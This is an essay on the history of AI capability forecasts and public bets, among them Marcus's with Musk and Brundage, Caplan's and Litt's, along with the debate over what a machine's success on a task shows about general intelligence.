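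This was good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but someone who read only the published examples might not have guessed that it succeeded about as often as it failed. Marcus and Davis also predicted that more data would make models more fluent but not trustworthy. In June 2022, Scott Alexander argued that newer versions had already fixed many of Marcus's examples and that larger models would fix most of the rest.

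Alexander was right about the examples. Leading models now answer the juice and lawyer problems correctly, but this is weak evidence because both have been online for six years. The newer questions in BrainBench, such as the one about returning a rental car, are better evidence. The best model got most of them right, while GPT-3 got fewer than half of Marcus's right. Marcus's broader complaint that models make things up still applies much more than any of his examples do.

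### The offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. His main reason was that systems trained on data do well in common situations, which have plenty of examples, and badly in rare ones. He thought AGI would need new tools, and seven years might not be enough to invent them, let alone turn them into products. He also guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a fully self-driving car that year or the next, and it didn't.

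To settle the bet, he and Davis listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just joining existing libraries together.
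- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five predicted tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, which he considered obvious. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that others had quickly raised the stakes to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host it alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's bet. Musk never replied, so the bet was never made, but the five predictions can still be checked.

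Marcus's 2022 predictions look doubtful, apart from the one about the cook. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also lists forecasts for his five tasks. Users gave a 99% chance that AI would pass the novel test before 2030, 90% for the proofs, and 96% that it would pass at least three of the five. The Riemann hypothesis case showed that a model can write formal mathematics on a very large scale, but turning *any* published proof into Lean is a different task. Nobody has judged the film, novel and code tasks under agreed rules. On robots, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use is even close to 1% as productive as a person.

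Marcus has done better against Musk's shorter deadlines. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. The next day, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged him to bet on it and again got no answer. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* later marked a similar forecast of Musk's as mostly false, though it added that AI's abilities are too uneven for a clear verdict. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million, but Musk did not accept.

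### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which the two published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
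| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn any published proof into checkable form |

Four of the tasks come from the bet offered to Musk. Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking task because they did not want their bet to depend on robots.

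Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. Each promised to donate his full amount whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities, which is the winner's right. Brundage therefore didn't need to be more than 91% confident to accept these odds, as he would in an ordinary bet (20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.91). Both men also warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide the outcome, which may take months. The judges will ask whether each task is feasible at a reasonable price, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so that AI doesn't fail a task just because no company expected to profit from it. The AI may be tailored somewhat to the tasks, but it can't be ten separate systems. The two sides made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The judges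 may now choose 20 papers from different areas, all with background material already in formal libraries, and the AI has to translate all 20.

To win, Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if it manages all six of the easier ones, it must also do two of the four hardest. The proof task is the most likely of those four, but AI would still need to produce a prize-level book, screenplay or discovery. One reader commented that these tasks go well beyond what AGI should require and that Marcus had got a good deal. That seems right, although Brundage agreed to the terms, and both men accepted that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

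In an early forecast, 54 Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged this prediction correct, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero".

That count is probably too low. Current models would very probably pass the questions about a new novel, for instance, though Marcus may be demanding a level of reliability that nobody has measured. He is also a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled. Brundage could offer the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came after Marcus's count, as a Nobel-level discovery, but the task allows "little or no human involvement", and a mathematician chose the approach. With a year left, Marcus still looks more likely to win, mainly because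 of the tasks involving books and screenplays. A win on those grounds would be weak evidence for his older view that systems built on deep learning would struggle with common sense.

### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the labour economics exam his students had just taken. He reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it scored 31 out of 100, and he thought it did a fine job of imitating a very weak student.

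In *AI Bet!*, Caplan then published a bet with Matthew Barnett, who was a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent exams to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A-minus on at least five of the six. If Barnett thinks the grading is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, who can replace an exam with an older one. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, in January 2023.

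Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. One of his readers replied that anyone who follows this rule will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that changes the world.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a reader gave it the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. It got full marks on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in the assigned reading. On the other four true-or-false questions, which required applying economic theory, it got 21 out of 40. In one of them it missed that licensing car mechanics reduces their number and so raises their wages. It got 32 out of 40 on the two longer questions, so it was doing more than reciting.

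Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his own blog post, but friends assured him that its training data was not that recent. A new exam was a better check. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 74 points out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A.

He had written down, or at least later recalled, how fast he expected progress to be: a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has a 50% chance of an A and the results are independent, the chance of at least five As in six is

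6 × (½)⁶ + (½)⁶ = 7/64,

or about 11%. On his own forecast, then, Caplan should have expected to win nearly nine times in ten. After GPT-4's first A he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%. By the same formula, this corresponds to about a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

Caplan wrote that base rates had clearly failed him, but he did not concede, because he might still win by luck and inflation was reducing the value of what he would owe. Barnett graded the exam himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and got the same result, but he was not sure that GPT-4 could already get As on five of six exams.

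The bet runs until 2029, but Barnett is almost certain to win it because ChatGPT outscored the best applicants to the University of Tokyo in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) accepts that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

### Two bets that sceptics gave up early

Barnett had been sceptical himself. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to somebody who saw a real chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet on a list of milestones. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces part of the list, which included a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, a high score on the MATH benchmark, a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, and a Tesla that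 makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one milestone happened by the end of 2025.

Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December. Progress on text and mathematics was enough to decide the bet without the robot or the car.

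By March 2025, Besiroglu was betting on the other side, against Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 AI would not produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The AI would have to work on its own and, according to Besiroglu's summary of the terms, cost no more than $100,000 per paper. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would be *involved* in such a paper by then.

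In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quoted Litt as saying that he now expected to lose his bet against AI's mathematical ability. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that nothing had yet met the bet's terms, but Litt expected something to do so very soon.

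By his own account, he saw in 2025 that models knew far more mathematics than any person, and he thought a person with that knowledge would almost automatically do excellent research. Since the models weren't doing such research, he assumed they lacked some essential abilities. He says some of these turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' knowledge could make up for them. He had also assumed that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now thinks the high-quality work models do covers only a small part of what mathematicians do.

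### Optimists who were wrong

Simon also made predictions beyond chess, writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In context the claim is less sweeping because, as Muehlhauser points out, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. Even so, no machine in 1980 came close to what he described.

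Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions also lists a more famous forecast, attributed to him in a 1970 *Life* article, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and presented a machine that could barely cope with straight corridors as nearly ready to explore the moon.

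I. J. Good, a mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, was unusual in giving a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which put it between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 11 years, his central estimate had slipped by about 15 years.

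Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known failed prediction of recent years. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus notes in *Promises are cheap* that the number of radiologists has kept growing and that some places have a shortage. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the result, so a program that read scans better than they do would not have made them unnecessary.

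AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Hinton's and Musk's. The one correct forecast was olympiad gold by 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so we can't infer from its 20% success rate how optimists do in general.

### Who gave dates, and how far off they were

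Most of the famous sceptical claims set no deadline. Hofstadter in 1979, Bender and Koller in 2020 and LeCun in 2022 all argued that something about the machine ruled out success, so their claims could not be wrong only about timing. Hofstadter's claim about chess stood for 18 years and LeCun's claim about the table for a little over one. Bender and Koller's claim about "three plus five" had already failed when it was published.

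The people who gave dates can be compared more directly.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be chess champion | 1967 | Happened 30 years late |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any human work | 1980 | At least 46 years late |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI will be substantially solved | About 1997 | Decades late at best |
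| Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists | 2021 | Missed, as he accepts |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | At most one milestone will happen | End of 2025 | Conceded two to three years before the deadline |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI will do at most two of five tasks | 2029 | Open |
| Caplan, 2023 | AI will get a mix of As and Bs | 2029 | First A about six years early |
| Marcus, 2024 | No AI will be smarter than every human | End of 2025 | Correct |
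| Litt, 2025 | No *Annals*-level papers by AI alone | 2030 | Conceded over three years before the deadline |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system will do more than four of ten tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |

The early optimists missed by decades and the recent sceptics by two to six years, but the smaller misses do not make the sceptics better forecasters. A 2023 prediction that something will not happen before 2029 can be wrong by at most six years. Relative to the time they allowed, Caplan and Litt did badly. Caplan expected to wait about six years for regular As and saw the first A within three months, and Litt gave up a bet of nearly five years after 17 months.

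Marcus has the best record of the recent sceptics who gave dates, because he predicted that very ambitious claims with deadlines a year or two away would prove false. His longer-term forecast, about the five tasks, is the most likely to be wrong.

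## When such a task is solved, what does that show about the task and the machine?

When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought after all. He could have concluded instead that Deep Blue was thinking. The same choice comes up whenever a machine does something that people believed only a general intelligence could do.

There are four ways to explain such a success. A single result is seldom enough to choose between them, but each predicts different further findings.

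| Explanation | What one should then find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task never needed general intelligence | A program that can do nothing else also does it | PIGEON beat a professional at GeoGuessr and can only locate photographs |
| The test was a poor measure | The machine loses its lead when somebody improves the test | Human translators beat Microsoft's system on sentences originally written in Chinese |
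| The machine has some general intelligence | It also does tasks that nobody trained it for | GPT-3 scored 88.3% on Winograd schemas without special training |
| The machine did only part of the task | Its failures cluster in certain kinds of case | ChatGPT topped the University of Tokyo's exam but got 25% on essay questions |

A specialised program's success is the clearest of these signs, because one example proves that a machine can do the task without general intelligence. Other machines may still do the task differently. GPT-5, for example, may locate photographs quite differently from PIGEON. Showing that a machine has some general intelligence takes much more evidence, because any one success could have a narrower cause.

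### The AI effect

People often choose the explanation that gives the machine the least credit. In *CV*, a web page about his career in computing, Larry Tesler dates his remark about this to around 1970. Writers usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but he says his words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The usual version turns a remark about human pride into a joke about what researchers call their field. Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they have to deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence.

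Daring Fireball (2016) quotes a remark, usually credited to the historian Pamela McCorduck, that a chorus of critics met each success in AI, from good checkers onwards, with "That's not thinking". McCorduck also wrote that the definition of "thinking" in this argument is social, not scientific. She believed that the argument had ended after the 1980s, and that the intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence had grown too old to continue it. However, academics were still having the argument in *Nature* in 2026.

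The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Prospect (2002), explained it differently: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". The magazine's example is handwriting recognition, which people stopped regarding as AI once it was a useful product. Brooks's explanation works well for Deep Blue, whose method anyone can follow, but less well for language models. Many people still deny that these models think, even though their developers cannot explain in detail how the models arrive at an answer.

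A technology can also gain the label "AI" rather than lose it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the philosophy of AI, points out that people did not call neural networks "AI" in the 1990s but do so now for marketing reasons.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, tested whether news about AI changes what people value in themselves. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that they considered distinctively human, such as having beliefs, feeling love and having a sense of humour. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw the traits this way. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human.

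People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, readers did not rate logic or language as less essential.

This supports only half of Tesler's remark. People did put more weight on what machines seem unable to do, but they did not put less weight on what machines can do. The study was also about being human, not about being intelligent. To test the AI effect directly, researchers would need to ask the same people whether a task requires intelligence, both before and after a machine does it.

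### When changing the standard is reasonable

Calling the AI effect a bias assumes that the old standard was right. Anyone who says that a task needs general intelligence is guessing about every possible way to do it, including ways nobody has thought of. A machine that does the task is new evidence about that guess, and changing the standard may be the right response. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge responded this way.

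Even people who think AGI already exists accept in principle that passing a test can show less about a machine than about a person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, computer scientists at Google and Stanford, discuss law and medical exams in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. When a person passes one, we assume they can also do many related things, because people who pass usually can. A model may have been trained on exactly the types of question in the exam, so the same score is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

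Agüera y Arcas and Norvig object when a critic accepts a test but adds that the system must also work in a particular way, for example by manipulating explicit symbols. If passing the test isn't enough, they argue, the critic should amend the test. This is a good rule because critics then have to name something the machine would get wrong, which others can check. They can't check a critic's claim if it is only that the machine's success "isn't real intelligence." Chollet followed the rule when he released harder puzzles, and so did Marcus when he agreed on ten tasks with Brundage.

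Sceptics accuse the other side of moving the standard too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, as in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence. They complain that people have since weakened the term to mean good benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They are right that these standards are easier to meet, although AGI has never had a single agreed definition.

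Money now also depends on how AGI is defined. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under an October 2025 agreement, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI. If OpenAI says it has done so, a panel of experts must verify the claim and will therefore have to decide what counts as AGI.

### How much should one success change your mind?

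Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let *G* mean that a machine has general intelligence and *E* that it has done a certain task. Then

odds of *G* afterwards = odds of *G* before × P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | not *G*).

Suppose you start with a 10% belief that the machine has general intelligence, and that a machine with general intelligence would do the task 95% of the time. If the machine does the task, how much your belief should change depends on how often a machine without general intelligence would succeed.

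| Assumption | Chance of success without general intelligence | Belief in general intelligence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The task almost certainly needs it | 1% | 91% |
| A narrower method is as likely to work as not | 50% | 17% |
| Developers trained the machine for this test | 90% | 10.5% |

So a success can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on a number that nobody knows beforehand.

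Now suppose that you are unsure about the task, and think the first two assumptions are equally likely. There are three ways in which the machine could succeed:

- It has general intelligence: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.
- It doesn't, the task needs it, and the machine succeeds anyway, perhaps because the answers leaked: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0045.
- It doesn't, and a narrower method works: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225.

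These probabilities add up to 0.3245, the overall probability of success. A success therefore changes both estimates. The probability that the machine has general intelligence rises from 10% to 0.095 / 0.3245, or 29%, and the probability that the task needs general intelligence falls from 50% to 16%.

Somebody who started with a 50% belief that the machine has general intelligence would end at 79%, and would still give a 40% chance that the task needs it. You would both have reasoned correctly from the same event, but you would describe it very differently. Thinking less of a task after a machine does it is therefore not a bias, unless your opinion of the machine never rises.

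### Did the other tasks follow?

The analogy with NP-completeness implies that once language models could translate well, they should have been able to do the other tasks too. The tasks that lagged behind are therefore a good test of the claim.

Driverless taxis now work well, but not everywhere. *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (WLRN, 2026) reports that Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was providing more than 400,000 trips a week in February and aimed for a million by the end of the year. By September it was open to the public in 14 American cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It has over 4,000 vehicles, and Tesla also offers driverless rides in several cities (dpa-AFX, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026).

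Waymo still expands one area at a time. In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The need for permits and depots probably explains some of this caution, but no company yet offers a car that will drive itself wherever a person could drive.

In 2025 Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* advised readers not to ask a robot. In July 2026 the start-up Sunday announced that its home robot, Memo, had folded laundry with 99.1% success in places it had not seen before. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) says the garments ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. This success did not extend to other household chores. Memo was also learning to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but its makers did not consider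 it reliable at any of these.

Robots are also still slow. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*, from December 2026, describes a purpose-built French robot that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's speed. It did about 12 hours of human work, so it may still be useful, but the standard in the researchers' surveys was the speed of a typical worker in a clothes shop. The article also mentions a home robot that does chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it, which is a reason to check whether a robot in a demonstration is working on its own.

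In the surveys, the Lego task required a robot to assemble any set from its instructions. The nearest result is from a Shanghai conference in July 2026. am730's *上海2026世界人工智能大會 6台機械人合作精確拼裝3.5米積木長城* (2026) reports that six robots built a 3.5-metre model of the Great Wall from more than 80,000 tiny toy bricks in 15 hours, without remote control, and corrected their own mistakes. This was impressive, but the robots built only one model.

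Language models can now design LEGO sets. Claude Opus 5.5 designed a 2,175-piece garden with a pagoda, according to *Open-source tool designs LEGO builds with more than 2,000 real pieces* in Tom's Hardware. Nobody had built any of the designs in real bricks, and the software does not check whether they would stand up.

Nobody seems to have reported a machine that beats the best human players at *Angry Birds*, although AI can now handle more complicated games. Tom's Hardware mentions that GPT-6 Astra cleared a starting area of *World of Warcraft* from one prompt, and that other AI systems have finished *Pokémon Red*.

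A peer reviewer has to follow a paper's argument, know the field and judge whether the result matters. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence tried adding an AI-written review to the human ones for its 2026 conference, but left the scores and decisions to people. In mathematics, software such as Lean can check a proof's logic for the reviewer, but it cannot determine which of the proof's ideas are new or important.

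Nobody could finish the task of handling unexpected situations, because no list of them is complete. There has been progress, and folding clothes in a stranger's house is a small example. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which medical models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, yet became unreliable after small changes to the questions. They also describe a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models kept giving confident ratings. Both studies used models that are now old, so the size of the problem today is uncertain.

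On this evidence, the claim that solving one such task solves them all is false. Waymo spent 17 years on driving, and separate companies worked on towels and toy bricks. One could defend the claim by saying that translation isn't solved until a machine can handle every possible text, but then nobody could test the claim.

A weaker claim, that the tasks people can do through text and images are closely related, seems much more plausible. The same few language models became able to handle translation, exams, jokes, photographs and mathematical proof within about four years.

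General models have also begun to help with physical tasks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes an experiment in which language models wrote control programs for robot arms and rewrote them when they failed. The robots learned to sort pins, cut zip ties and fit graphics cards into computers. One model alone needed almost five hours to master a task, while eight working together needed about two.

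This is the closest thing so far to a reduction in the sense of complexity theory, since a machine that is good at programming used that skill to solve a different problem. It is still far from a general method. The 99% success rate allowed up to eight attempts at each step. If the attempts had been independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would have reached the same figure (1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99). But each attempt drew on the previous failure, so the success rate on a first attempt is unclear.

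### One model or many programs

Before language models, a different program usually solved each task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite MYCIN, which only diagnosed and recommended treatment for bacterial infections, SYSTRAN, which only translated, and Deep Blue, which only played chess. In such cases the generality came from people, who chose the task, collected the data and designed a program around it.

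The earlier calculation shows why it matters that one model now does many tasks. Suppose a machine without general intelligence would have a 50% chance of doing each of five tasks. If five separate programs do one task each, the belief that any given program has general intelligence rises only from 10% to 17%. If a single model does all five, and its successes are independent, the factor of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 applies five times, which multiplies the odds by about 25 and raises the belief to 73%.

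But a language model's successes are not independent. Learning from a vast amount of text about history, medicine and law may explain why it does well at all three. If one such cause explained all five successes, they would count as one, and the belief would stay at 17%. The truth presumably lies between these figures.

Failures can matter more than successes. Suppose a generally intelligent machine has a 5% chance of failing a sixth task, and other machines have a 50% chance. A failure then divides the odds that the machine is generally intelligent by ten, which lowers the probability from 73% to 22%. This is why sceptics collect mistakes that no competent person would make. But if a generally intelligent machine would fail the task 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 62%. Many people also fail at logic puzzles and invent memories, so sceptics need to show that people rarely make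 the mistake in question.

The most informative tasks are those nobody had in mind when training the model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stress that a model can follow a description of a new task. For example, one can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask the model for some. Working out where a photograph was taken is not as good an example, because PIGEON, a narrow program, can do it too.

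The breadth of a model's abilities is harder to interpret now than in 2023, because developers train models on a growing number of specific skills. A model that can do a thousand tasks may have been trained on most of them.

### Do current models already have general intelligence?

The 2023 essay argued that models such as ChatGPT and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. It was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any kind of program. They considered the 2023 models general in the same way, since the models covered almost any topic, many kinds of task and dozens of languages, and could learn from instructions. They saw invented court cases and arithmetic mistakes as flaws in a general system rather than evidence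 that the system was narrow.

Some researchers thought that generality comes in degrees. When a test of five-digit sums gives credit only for fully correct answers, small models fail every problem and larger ones suddenly pass. If the test includes shorter sums and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise gradually with model size. Some of the surprise when a machine solves a task may therefore come from all-or-nothing marking.

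Marcus (2023) replied within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He recalled Minsky's summer project on computer vision, a problem he considered still far from solved.

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, all at the University of California, San Diego, made a bolder case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They took general intelligence to mean the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued that no person can do everything, so a machine need not be perfect, know every subject or think as people do to have it.

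They proposed judging models as we judge one another, by gathering evidence from behaviour. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels, and pointed out that hardly anyone reaches the third.

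The comment also answers objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces along with philosophers' replies. To the objection that models have no body, it answers that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice, and nobody thought him less intelligent. To the objection that models rarely act unless asked, it answers that the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, it answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength is as good as one who reached it in a year. This last answer fails if Chollet is right that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns.

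The best reply to the rule that machines and people should be judged by the same behaviour comes from Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics. In Daily Nous, he asks readers to imagine a table that lists a good response to every possible message. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would pass any written test without any intelligence. He accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but says the example still proves that behaviour and intelligence are different things.

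Maudlin adds that where behaviour comes from is a legitimate part of the evidence. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations. In Bayesian terms, P(*E* | not *G*) is much higher for a machine built to reproduce human text than for a person. He is right, so the same exam result can, without any prejudice, be strong evidence about a student and weak evidence about a model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same point about exams. But this is a reason to use better tests, such as problems that nobody has solved before, not to ignore the results.

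In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that human minds are black boxes, whereas we know how language models work, because people designed them to predict tokens. He argues that this mechanism explains their behaviour, so we don't need to assume they are intelligent. He would accept a machine as AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

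This argument is less convincing. "It predicts the next token" describes what a model produces, but not how it arrives at a good prediction in the middle of a proof. As Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four writers, told Johnson, "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's condition would also make a rule of the habit Brooks noticed, of withdrawing credit once we can explain something, and so would exclude any machine that people fully understood, however capable it was.

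Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar argument from psychology. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Nobody took this as proof that pigeons reason abstractly. The example is a fair warning against inferring abstract reasoning from any one skill, but a system that could also pass law exams would need a different explanation.

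They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence either way, because productivity gains also depend on how quickly companies adopt AI and what they use it for. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not a part of it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's early results on Erdős problems partly because some of those problems were obscure. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof arguably belongs on the highest of the *Nature* comment's three levels. Their complaint that models depend on people to set tasks and check results has held up better, even for this proof.

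The rest of the dispute is mostly about what "general" covers. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, and then calls it biased to expect the skills humans use to move their bodies. Robots still cannot reliably make coffee, but this is evidence against AGI only if those skills count. Will Conner, in the same discussion, thought it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals when its situation changes, and that the comparison with the Oracle did not answer this.

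Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's argument to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. Another test score will not persuade someone who rejects that theory.

*Turing cycles* instead rejects the yes-or-no question. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This fits the evidence better, because the same models can do research mathematics and still fall short of ordinary people in other ways. The view is closer to the optimists' than it sounds, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wanted a scorecard with many dimensions.
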